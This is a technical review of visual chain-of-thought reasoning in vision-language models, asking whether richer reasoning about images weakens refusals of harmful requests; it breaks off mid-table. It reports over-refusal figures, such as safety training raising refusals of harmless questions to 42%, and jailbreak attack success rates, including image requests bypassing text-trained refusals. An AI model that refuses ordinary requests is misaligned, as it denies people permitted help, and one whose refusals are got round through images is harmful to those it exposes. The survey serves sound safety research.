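# Visual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Vision-Language Models and Its Effect on Refusals

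## Background: how a model sees an image, reasons in steps and refuses

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, and in some cases images. People use these models to ask about photographs, charts, scanned documents and screenshots. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. A trace about an image is a visual chain of thought, whether its steps are words, marked regions, edited images or generated images. Developers also train these models to refuse requests that they classify as harmful. It is not yet known whether a model that reasons more richly about an image also refuses harmful requests less reliably.

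### From a photograph to an answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple early example. One of LLaVA's training examples contains a photograph of three people beside a black SUV in an underground car park, with suitcases and backpacks around them. The accompanying question is "What challenges do these people face?"

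The photograph goes to the encoder first. The encoder cuts it into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch shows and something of its surroundings. LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide, it produces 256 vectors. The language model cannot use them yet, because it works with vectors of a different length. So the connector multiplies each one by a matrix W:

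H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, and H has the same dimension as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. The question's words become vectors too, and the language model receives a single sequence, part picture and part text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs again. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … x_L is therefore a product:

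p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × … × p(x_L | image, question, x₁ … x_L₋₁)

Training increases this product for the answers in the data. For the car park, the target answer is that the people have to fit all their luggage into the SUV. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write that answer from text, giving it captions and the coordinates of the objects instead of the photograph. They then trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained W and the language model together, on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning answers. The second stage matters later in this report because it also changes the weights of a language model that may already have had safety training.

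Newer models keep this basic design but add to it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one token. Features from three levels of the encoder also feed directly into the first three layers of the language model. In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Not all models follow the three-part scheme. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-12B has no image encoder and maps raw pixel patches into the language model's space with one matrix multiplication, yet came first among 18 open models at judging relative distance.

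In the basic design, the encoder processes each image once, before the model starts generating text. The model can use the stored image vectors for every later token, but it does not encode the image again.

### Why written steps help

Reasoning in written steps first became common in text-only models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompt. Prompts usually showed a few questions with just their final answers before asking a new question. They replaced those answers with worked solutions. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example with just the final answer, but subtracted, added and reached 9 after an example with written steps. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, and were tiny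 or negative for single-step problems.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. This raised a large GPT-3 model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another such set, its accuracy roughly quadrupled, to 40.7%. Worked examples still did better. In Wei and colleagues' results, which the paper includes for comparison, they raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, by contrast, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

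Writing out steps could improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time or by helping it recall relevant facts. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations. The model did about as well as with no steps when it wrote a row of dots instead, or when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the content of the steps matters, and they have to come before the answer.

One theoretical reason that reasoning in steps helps is that a language model has a fixed number of layers, so information can pass through only that many stages in one run. A longer question adds computation at each stage but does not add stages. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that the number of stages grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input, so a trace of T tokens means T runs, each building on the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently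 Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T such steps let a model with a constant number of layers solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, a far larger class of problems than it can solve in a single run. In the apple problem, the written "3" is an intermediate result that the model uses in the next step.

Experiments on mathematics agree with the theory. When He et al. erased the traces of open reasoning models just before the final answer, accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a trace's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the trace. The effect can also occur without prompting. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K when fine-tuned with intermediate steps and 5.2%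 when fine-tuned without them.

None of this shows that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. He and colleagues state that their theorems do not require the trace to be faithful, or even readable by humans.

### From prompting to reasoning models

Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long trace before it answers, so it does not need a prompt telling it to reason in steps. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first widely known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Starting from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, it sampled many attempts at problems with checkable answers and rewarded those that reached the correct answer and followed a set format. This method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of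 the steps. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. In some of that text, the model checked and revised its earlier steps.

Vision-language models followed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which comes in "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions. The thinking version was fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. In one training stage, the language part of Qwen3-VL learned from a stronger model's outputs, using only text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits this stage with improving reasoning about images as well as text. Reasoning skill carries over from text to images, at least in this model family, but refusals have carried over less reliably.

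### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers add refusals afterwards, most simply through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example outputs. The examples mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful requests followed by a refusal, and training raises the probability of each target answer token by token, as in the earlier example of the luggage in the car park. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) contain no images. They started as harmful web text, which a generative model rewrote as conversations where the assistant declines and briefly explains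 why.

Preference training uses comparisons or scores. The developer can supply a better and a worse response to the same request, and training shifts probability from the worse to the better. Or a second model, trained on human or machine labels, can score the first model's responses. DeepSeek built such a scorer for R1 from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It judged safety on the reasoning trace and the answer together, but helpfulness on the final answer alone.

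These methods change a model's internal computation differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three language models in three ways: on plain refusals, on refusals preceded by reasoning, and on preferences. Training on reasoning produced a distinct internal computation in all three models. But no method produced refusals that were at once spread across many components, harmless to general ability and easy to correct with small edits.

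Refusal training can be shallow. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot", and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training in Llama and Gemma models mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. In a reasoning model, those first tokens belong to the reasoning trace, so it is unclear whether a model trained to refuse at the start of an answer will still do so after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

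A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A jailbreak is an input built to cause the first error, by obtaining a harmful response that the model is trained to refuse. Researchers measure these failures by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a response judged harmful. The second error is called over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which shares a verb with requests about violence. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute over-refusal to harmful training requests that also contain harmless wording, because the model learns to associate both with refusal. A low attack success rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that refused every request would score zero.

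### Why text safety data may not cover images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used LLaVA's method to add vision to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained language model, after filtering unsafe material out of the training data. The attack success rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and on requests with images it was 96.2%. The vision training had weakened the model's existing refusals, which hardly applied to images anyway.

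They then tried preference training on a second model, Tulu-2-VL, once with text-only safety data and once with data that paired images and text.

| Tulu-2-VL | Attack success, text requests | Attack success, image requests | Refusal of harmless text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Text-only preference data | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Image-and-text preference data | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

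Text data helped with text but had almost no effect on images. The two datasets differ in more than whether they include images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, but the other differences alone are unlikely to explain a 77-point gap. The last column shows the downside.

These are small models from 2024, and newer ones do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Five of them refused more than 90% of harmful written questions, whatever image came with them. When the written request was neutral and the harm was in the image, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% across models for harmful photographs, and from 61.7% to 100% for images that contained the harmful content as written words. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on text,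 including text the model reads off an image, than on what the image depicts. They also found an average of 88 neurons per model on which refusals of harmful text depend, but no similarly small set for images.

One proposed explanation is that image vectors and word vectors occupy different regions of the language model's input space, so training on text does not cover the region that images occupy. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between these regions respond unsafely more often. This is a correlation, but narrowing the gap during training also improved safety.

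### The open question and its three readings

The question is whether a vision-language model complies with more of a fixed set of harmful requests involving images when its reasoning is richer. "Richer" can mean three different things, and each needs a different experiment.

**Does training for reasoning weaken refusals?** This question compares a reasoning model with its base model, the model it was trained from, so the weights differ. In text, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1 less safe than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. However, both models descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base and each had its own further training, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. There is also evidence that reasoning in the training data can help. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), removing the reasoning traces from the refusal examples, while keeping them for harmless questions, made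 Qwen3 models less safe. Safety may therefore depend more on what a model learns to reason about than on whether it learns to reason.

**Does switching reasoning on weaken refusals?** Testing this requires a model that can run with or without a reasoning trace on the same weights, and not every model can. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) explains that Gemma 4 has a setting that turns thinking on or off, whereas the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL have separate weights, and thinking cannot be turned off in the thinking version. A comparison between the two Qwen3-VL versions therefore belongs with the evidence on training, however it is labelled.

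There is some reason to expect that turning on thinking has little effect on refusals. The proofs about written steps concern problems that need many dependent operations, and recognising a harmful request may not be one of them. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied open reasoning models in text. From a model's internal state before any visible thinking, they could predict whether it would eventually refuse with about 88% balanced accuracy. This doesn't show that the early state causes the refusal, and thinking could still change the outcome in some cases. It may do so more often with images. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.6% of openly harmful written questions, and its thinking variant refused 98.5%. When harmful photographs came with a neutral request, the two models refused 93.4% and 50.8% of the time.

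**Does a longer or more visual trace weaken refusals?** The model reasons in every condition, and the experimenter varies the length or medium of the trace. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thinking about images, where the model encodes the picture once and reasons in words, from thinking with images, where new or altered images enter the trace, such as an enlarged detail or a diagram with an added line. Length and medium need separate tests because a longer trace in words adds text, which refusal training covers best, while a visual trace adds images, which it covers worst. These images also arrive after the user's request, where ordinary refusal examples contain no pictures.

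Training a model to reason and having it produce a reasoning trace can affect refusals differently. A model might refuse less often after the training, but still refuse more often with the trace on than with it off.

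## Getting a model to reason about an image in words

Researchers first needed questions with both a picture and a worked explanation to extend chain of thought from text to images. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a dataset of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science lessons. About half of the questions have an image, nine in ten have an explanation of the correct answer, and most have a "lecture", a paragraph of general background. In one question, the model has to decide whether a baby opening a cabinet door applies a push or a pull. The lecture defines both words, and the explanation is that the force is a pull because it is directed toward the baby's hand.

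The language models that Lu and colleagues tested could not read images, so a separate captioning model described each picture in text. Lu and colleagues compared answers alone with answers followed by a lecture and an explanation. With the lecture and explanation, GPT-3, which had two solved examples in its prompt, gained 1.20 points and reached 75.17%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model that they fine-tuned on ScienceQA's training questions, gained 3.99 points and reached 74.11%.

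In both cases the model gave its answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced it. The gains must have come from the explanations in GPT-3's two examples and in UnifiedQA's training data. When GPT-3 wrote the explanation first, as in ordinary chain of thought, its accuracy on 1,000 test questions fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%, depending on what it wrote and in which order. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to length, since a model that writes a long text first may stop early or run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. GPT-3 scored 94.13% when given the human-written lecture and explanation for each test question, but such explanations can state the answer outright, so that score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

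### Multimodal-CoT: putting the image into the rationale

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found a different cause. They fine-tuned a language model with about 200 million parameters on the text of ScienceQA, without the images. It got 81.63% of the test questions right when it gave only the answer, and 69.32% when it first wrote a rationale (the lecture and explanation). The outputs never reached 400 tokens and the model's limit was 512, so length could not explain the lower score.

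To find out where the errors arose, they split the task into two stages:

R = F(X)

A = F(X′)

X is the question with its context, answer options and, in the full method, the image. R is the rationale and A is the answer. X′ is X with R added to the text. Zhang and colleagues write F for both stages because the architecture is the same, but they train two separate models, one to write rationales and one to answer. The answering model learns from human-written rationales, but at test time it receives the other model's rationales, including any mistakes.

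With text only, the two-stage version scored 78.57%, still below the model that gave no rationale. In one failure, the question was "Will these magnets attract or repel each other?" and the picture showed the north pole of one magnet facing the south pole of the other. The model wrote that the two south poles were closest and that like poles repel, so it answered that the magnets would repel. The rest of its reasoning was correct, but the invented south pole made the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen errors and found an invented detail of this kind in 56% of them.

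Errors like this are hard to detect by measuring word overlap with the human-written rationales. The generated rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 on one such measure, ROUGE-L. The magnet rationale differs from the correct one by only a few words, but those words determine the answer.

The model had little chance of doing better because it had to describe a picture it had never received. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of giving it information about the image. Adding a caption to the text raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while adding image features (vectors from an image encoder) raised it by almost seven.

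| Setup, smaller model | Accuracy on ScienceQA |
|---|---|
| Answer only, text | 81.63% |
| Rationale then answer in one output, text | 69.32% |
| Two stages, text | 78.57% |
| Two stages, text and captions | 79.37% |
| Two stages, text and image features | 85.31% |
| Answer only, text and image features | 82.62% |

Where LLaVA places image vectors next to the word vectors, Multimodal-CoT mixes the image into the word vectors, in three steps. First, much as in LLaVA, an encoder and a learned matrix produce patch vectors of the same length as the word vectors. Second, the model computes how relevant each patch is to each word and takes a weighted average of the patches for that word:

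H_attn = softmax(H_language · H_visionᵀ / √d) · H_vision

H_language holds the word vectors, H_vision holds the patch vectors, and d is their length. Third, a gate sets how much of the image information to mix in:

λ = sigmoid(W_l · H_language + W_v · H_attn)

H_fuse = (1 − λ) · H_language + λ · H_attn

W_l and W_v are learned matrices, and each value of λ lies between 0 and 1. Values near 0 leave the word vector almost unchanged, while values near 1 replace most of it with image information. In the magnet question, this lets the vector for "magnets" pick up information from the patches that show the poles. The model then generates the rationale or the answer from H_fuse.

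With image features, the two-stage model corrected 60.7% of the errors that had come from invented details, including the one about the magnets. The last row of the table is a fairer test of the rationale because both models have the image, and there writing a rationale adds 2.7 points. The image features add only one point when the model answers directly, but 6.7 points when it writes a rationale first. So a model that reasons in writing depends more on seeing the image correctly, because its answer builds on the rationale's description of the image.

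Invented details do not explain the whole drop from 81.63% to 69.32%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to give the answer before the rationale, and it scored 69.68%. Since a rationale that comes after the answer cannot make that answer wrong, training one small model to produce both in a single output must have reduced accuracy in some other way. It is unclear why UnifiedQA gained from giving the answer first in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

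A larger version of Multimodal-CoT, with 738 million parameters, scored 90.45% on ScienceQA, above the 88.40% scored by human test takers. This was then a record for a published method, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The method was also specialised. Without further training, it scored 28.7% on MMMU, a broader test of questions with images, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56.8%. Among 50 of its remaining errors on ScienceQA, 80% involved what Zhang and colleagues call commonsense, which includes reading maps and counting objects. Another 6% were wrong answers with a correct or empty rationale.

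### Prompts that need no training

Multimodal-CoT was trained on more than 12,000 questions, most of them with human-written explanations. Prompting needs no such data, and it works on models that users cannot retrain. Researchers have tried to get more of the image into the reasoning by asking the model for a description or a structured list, and by marking the image itself.

The simplest of these methods is to describe the image first. A model writes a caption, and the same model or another one answers with the caption in its prompt. This works even with a language model that cannot read images, and a person can check the caption for mistakes. It uses extra tokens, and anything the caption leaves out is lost if the answering model cannot also see the image. For example, a model that captions a picture of two magnets without receiving the question may not mention which poles face each other.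 *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of reasoning in words, argues that stronger reasoning cannot make up for this loss, because some spatial information disappears when a model turns an image into text. The argument is most convincing when the answering model receives only the caption. A vision-language model still has the image vectors in its context while it writes, although it may make little use of them.

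Writing a caption first might also make a model refuse more often when a photograph is harmful. Li and colleagues found that refusal depends more on text than on what a photograph depicts, and a caption puts the photograph's content into text before the model answers. The captioning experiments on ScienceQA did not test this because they contained no harmful requests.

Captions often list objects without making clear how they relate. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, address this with a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relationships between them. The method prompts the same model twice. The first prompt includes the image and the question, and asks for a scene graph in JSON format of everything relevant to the question. The second adds the scene graph to the image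 and question, and asks for the answer. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a picture as water in a bottle when it answered directly, but correctly described a bottle in water when it used a scene graph.

They compared this with answering directly and with the plain instruction to think step by step, which Kojima and colleagues introduced for text. The scores below are accuracies on the image questions of SEEDBench, a general test of perception and reasoning.

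| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Scene graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2% | 37.6% | 56.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Sphinx | 71.6% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4V | 69.1% | 72.5% | 74.0% |

The plain instruction raised GPT-4V's score but lowered the scores of the three open models. On Winoground, however, where a model has to match two images to two captions that swap objects or relations, it helped all four models when Mitra and colleagues counted only pairs in which every match was correct. GPT-4V got 33.5% of these pairs right with direct answers, 41.0% with plain steps and 43.3% with a scene graph, so most of its gain did not depend on the scene graph.

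In a separate test on seven SEEDBench skills, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 69.9% with direct answers, 70.7% when it wrote a caption first and 72.1% when it wrote a scene graph first. The caption alone gave about a third of the gain. Also asking for each object's coordinates lowered the score to 70.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model did not benefit from scene graphs. The method also needs a second request for every question, and Mitra and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to documents, which are mostly text. The model writes the scene graph itself, so misidentifying an object can lead to a wrong answer, as the invented south pole did. Researchers have kept using the method. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) includes nearly the same pair of prompts.

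Set-of-Mark prompting adds numbers to the image instead of asking for a description. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, first use a segmentation model to divide the picture into regions, such as a laptop, a lamp and a chair. A program then draws a number on each region. It starts with the smallest region, excludes any area that a smaller region already covers, and places each number as far as possible from the region's edges. GPT-4V can then refer to "9" instead of describing the laptop on the right. Each number belongs to one region, so a reader or a program can check which part of the picture the model means.

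Yang and colleagues tested this on a task in which GPT-4V has to find the object that a phrase describes. Accuracy was 25.7% when the model had to write out coordinates and 86.4% when it could name a mark. The test covered only 177 objects in 100 images, because GPT-4V had no API yet and the researchers had to enter every image into ChatGPT by hand. The difference in accuracy overstates how much the marks improved the model's perception of the image, because with marks it only had to choose among regions that the segmentation model had already located.

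The method depends on that outside model. When Yang and colleagues replaced its outlines with correct ones, the average overlap between GPT-4V's chosen regions and the right ones rose from 75.6% to 90.1%. Marks can also hide small objects or be ambiguous. When asked which mark was the person in a photograph, GPT-4V named the mark on the person's backpack. Numbered marks are confusing on an image that already contains numbers, such as an arithmetic worksheet. Yang and colleagues also tried open models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, which could hardly read the marks. Set-of-Mark makes all its changes to the image before the model starts to write, whereas some later models make their own crops and sketches while they reason.

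### When steps help and when they hurt

The mixed results on SEEDBench left it unclear which tasks benefit from written steps. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested most of its models on the same 1,130 questions with two prompts, one asking for the answer alone and one asking for a step-by-step solution. Of the questions, 837 need several steps of reasoning and 293 mainly test whether the model recognises what is in the picture. Asking for steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the reasoning questions from 35.5% to 40.6%, but lowered it on the recognition questions from 72.0% to 71.0%. InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller open model, gained only 0.9 points on reasoning and lost 6.8 on recognition.

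Answering step by step lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on reasoning questions by 4.8 points but raised that of the larger 72-billion-parameter version by 2.4 points. The larger model still lost 6.5 points on recognition.

This design is partly circular. Jiang and colleagues first sorted the questions into reasoning and recognition by checking whether step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B, and human experts then reviewed the result. Questions on which it didn't help were therefore more likely to be classed as recognition. This affects the results for those two models most. Several models trained for reasoning also ignored the instruction to answer directly, and Jiang and colleagues mark the comparisons for those models as unreliable.

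Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, grouped questions by type of task instead, and found a similar pattern across 14 models not specially trained for reasoning. On average, reasoning steps raised scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 in science, but lowered them by 4.8 points in counting objects, 4.6 in locating a described object and 3.3 on questions that require outside knowledge. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to improve, while smaller ones often did worse. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effects may have changed.

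The gains appear on problems where the model can do much of the work in text. In a mathematics problem, once the model has read the diagram, it can mostly calculate in words and symbols. When a question involved several images, the models tended to caption each one first, without being told to, and then reason about the captions. To test how much the visual part matters, Jin and colleagues split problems into smaller questions, some about the picture and some that needed only text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the questions about the picture. In logic puzzles, more than 80% of the failures came from faulty reasoning about visual information.

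Newer models show the same difference, though it is smaller. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, compares thinking and non-thinking versions of nine models. When a question required combining several frames, thinking added 3.9 points on average and helped eight of the nine models. When the current view was enough to answer, thinking lowered scores by one point on average. Qwen3-VL, one of the models tested, has separate weights for its thinking and non-thinking versions, so not all of the difference comes from the written steps. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), thinking raised the score of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B by 3.8 points on videos without subtitles and by 5.8 points with subtitles, which gave the model more text to reason about. Thinking lowered KimiVL-16B's score by 3.3 points in both conditions.

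These averages suggest that reasoning steps could affect refusals in both directions. A model that reasons in writing might be slightly more likely to miss a weapon in a photograph, because noticing one is a recognition task. Realising that a harmless-looking picture and question add up to a harmful request means combining two pieces of information, which steps tend to help with. The benchmarks measure accuracy, not refusals, so both effects are only hypotheses to test.

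Reasoning in steps can lower scores substantially when images are hard to recognise, as in medicine. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five sets of medical image questions. All seven did worse on average when they reasoned in steps than when they answered directly. Google's Gemini-3-Flash fell from 72.13% to 67.04%, and Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model, fell from 76.42% to 62.09%. In the same study, steps improved Qwen3-VL's results on general benchmarks, so the prompt was not generally harmful. The prompts also asked for different answer formats (a single word or phrase for direct answers, a marked final answer after the steps), which could account for part of the gap.

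Wu and colleagues suspected that the models misread the images and then reasoned from the mistake. To test this, they gave models a box around the relevant region and a description of the image from a stronger medical model. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B had scored 71.91% when answering directly and 66.16% when writing out reasoning steps. With both aids, it scored 84.35% and 84.45% respectively, so writing steps no longer lowered its accuracy. Incorrect boxes and descriptions severely lowered accuracy when the model wrote steps. These results support captioning an image before reasoning about it, provided that the caption is accurate, but a user who already has an expert's description needs the model's help less.

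Some of the advantage of direct answers may come from guessing. When Wu and colleagues blurred the images or replaced them with black ones, accuracy fell sharply for step-by-step answers but stayed fairly high for direct ones. A model that still does well on a black image is guessing from the wording of the question, and it is less free to do so once it has described what it sees.

The length of the trace also affects accuracy. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) took three models trained for reasoning, interrupted their traces at various points and had them answer immediately. Accuracy rose over the early part of the trace, then levelled off and began to fall. On two benchmarks that rely heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak. In one of the models, 55% of the errors came from misreading the image and 33% from faulty logic. In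 about a third of the misreadings, the model had given a correct answer at an earlier stopping point. That count is generous because any one of several attempts could be right by luck, but it suggests that a model can read an image correctly at first and then misread it as the trace gets longer.

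## Training a model on written reasoning about images

A prompt can only bring out reasoning that a model is already able to produce. *LLaVA-CoT* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the same structured-reasoning prompt on two models, using their average score across six sets of reasoning questions. The prompt raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 71.8 to 74.1. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a smaller open model from Meta, scored 56.9 with or without it. After training on about 99,000 examples of structured reasoning, the Llama model scored 63.1 with no special prompt.

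Researchers have trained vision-language models on written reasoning about images using supervised fine-tuning, which developers also use to teach refusals. Each reasoning example consists of an image, a question, a reasoning trace and an answer.

### From questions to a trained model

The developer first collects questions with images and known answers, usually from public datasets. Most of these datasets have only short answers, so a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the reasoning traces. A program then deletes traces that break the required format, are too short or repeat themselves, and usually checks the teacher's final answer against the known one. The remaining traces get a fixed layout, with tags that separate the reasoning from the answer. The developer then trains a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce them, a process known as distillation.

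Training minimises a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_(I,Q,Y) Σ_t log P_θ(Y_t | I, Q, Y_<t)

I is the image, Q is the question and Y is the target text (the trace followed by the answer). Y_t is the token at position t, Y_<t is everything before it, and θ is the model's weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of probabilities from the LLaVA example. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign means that lower is better. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

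Every token has the same weight in this sum, so the words that name the poles in the magnet rationale count no more than any others. The loss measures only how well the student predicts the teacher's text, so if the teacher misread the image, the student lowers its loss by learning to write the same mistake.

### LLaVA-CoT: four fixed stages

LLaVA-CoT writes every response in four tagged stages. In one example, the image shows three bottles of wine with price labels, and the task is to find the total price of the Merlot and the Cabernet. In the summary stage, the model writes a plan to find the two prices and add them. In the caption stage, it describes the relevant parts of the image, including a Merlot at $139.99 and a Cabernet at $109.99. It adds the prices in the reasoning stage and gives the answer in the conclusion, the only stage meant for the user.

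The questions came from ten public datasets covering photographs, charts, documents, geometry and science. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the correct answer, and told it that its conclusion had to match that answer. They deleted refusals and responses that broke the format or disagreed with the known answer. Because GPT-4o already had the answer, a matching conclusion is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound.

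They trained all the weights of the Llama model on the result, and compared it with several alternatives on six general benchmarks.

| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.6 |
| Trained on the datasets' original answers | 59.0 |
| Trained on traces without stage tags | 60.9 |
| Trained on traces with stage tags | 62.4 |
| Trained on traces with stage tags, plus search | 65.5 |

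Training on traces added 5.8 points, compared with 2.4 for training on the same questions with their original answers. Two further tests suggest that the extra gain depends on having the stages in a sensible order. On the reasoning questions, the full method scored 63.1, a model trained on the stages as separate tasks scored 57.7, and one trained on the stages in shuffled order scored 58.2.

The gains were mostly in reasoning. On MMStar, one of the six benchmarks, the mathematics score rose from 45.2 to 64.0 and the science score from 32.8 to 44.8. The fine-grained perception score rose only from 46.4 to 46.8, while training on the original answers raised it to 48.0. So writing a caption before reasoning did little to help the model perceive small details.

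The last row of the table adds a search when the model answers. The model writes one summary and then four captions. A separate reward model scores the captions, and the program keeps the best two. The model then makes two attempts at the reasoning stage from each caption, and the reward model scores those too. If too few attempts reach a preset score, the program returns to the caption stage and tries again, up to three times. Going back matters because correct arithmetic can't fix a misread price. In the wine example, the caption was right, but without search the model added the prices up to $149.99. With search it reached $249.98. The often-quoted 9.4-point improvement over the Llama model is for the reasoning questions and includes search, so it compares many attempts and an outside scorer with a single attempt.

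Two related models, Mulberry and LlamaV-o1, are included here mainly because safety researchers have tested them. *Mulberry* (2024) replaced the single teacher with a tree search in which several models jointly propose and select reasoning steps, so the number of steps varies with the question. Training on the resulting 260,000 traces raised average scores across eight benchmarks by 4.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 7.5 points for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. LlamaV-o1 (2025) also starts from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. Its developers trained it first on summaries and captions, then on complete reasoning traces.

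### Visual CoT: looking again at one region

LLaVA-CoT describes the image in words and does not process it again. In *Visual CoT*, Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to identify the region needed to answer a question, then gave it an enlarged view of that region. Their dataset has 438,000 questions, each with an answer and a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the relevant part of the image). The box covers 13.2% of the image on average. About 98,000 of the questions also have written reasoning steps.

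One of these questions is "What appliance is to the right of the cabinet?" The steps are to find the cabinet, look to its right, look for an appliance there and name it. These steps would suit almost any kitchen, but the box is specific to this photograph. It measures 43 by 23 pixels and contains a microwave.

The model, VisCoT, first receives the whole image and writes the coordinates of a box. A program then cuts out a square centred on the box, at least as large as the image encoder's input (224 by 224 pixels in the smaller version), and shifts the square if it would extend past the edge of the image. The same encoder processes the square, and the model answers with both sets of image vectors in its context. During training, the program uses the correct box instead of the model's.

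Shao and colleagues tested how much the choice of region matters by varying the region while keeping the model the same. ChatGPT scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Region shown again | Average, 12 datasets | Scanned receipts | Bird photographs |
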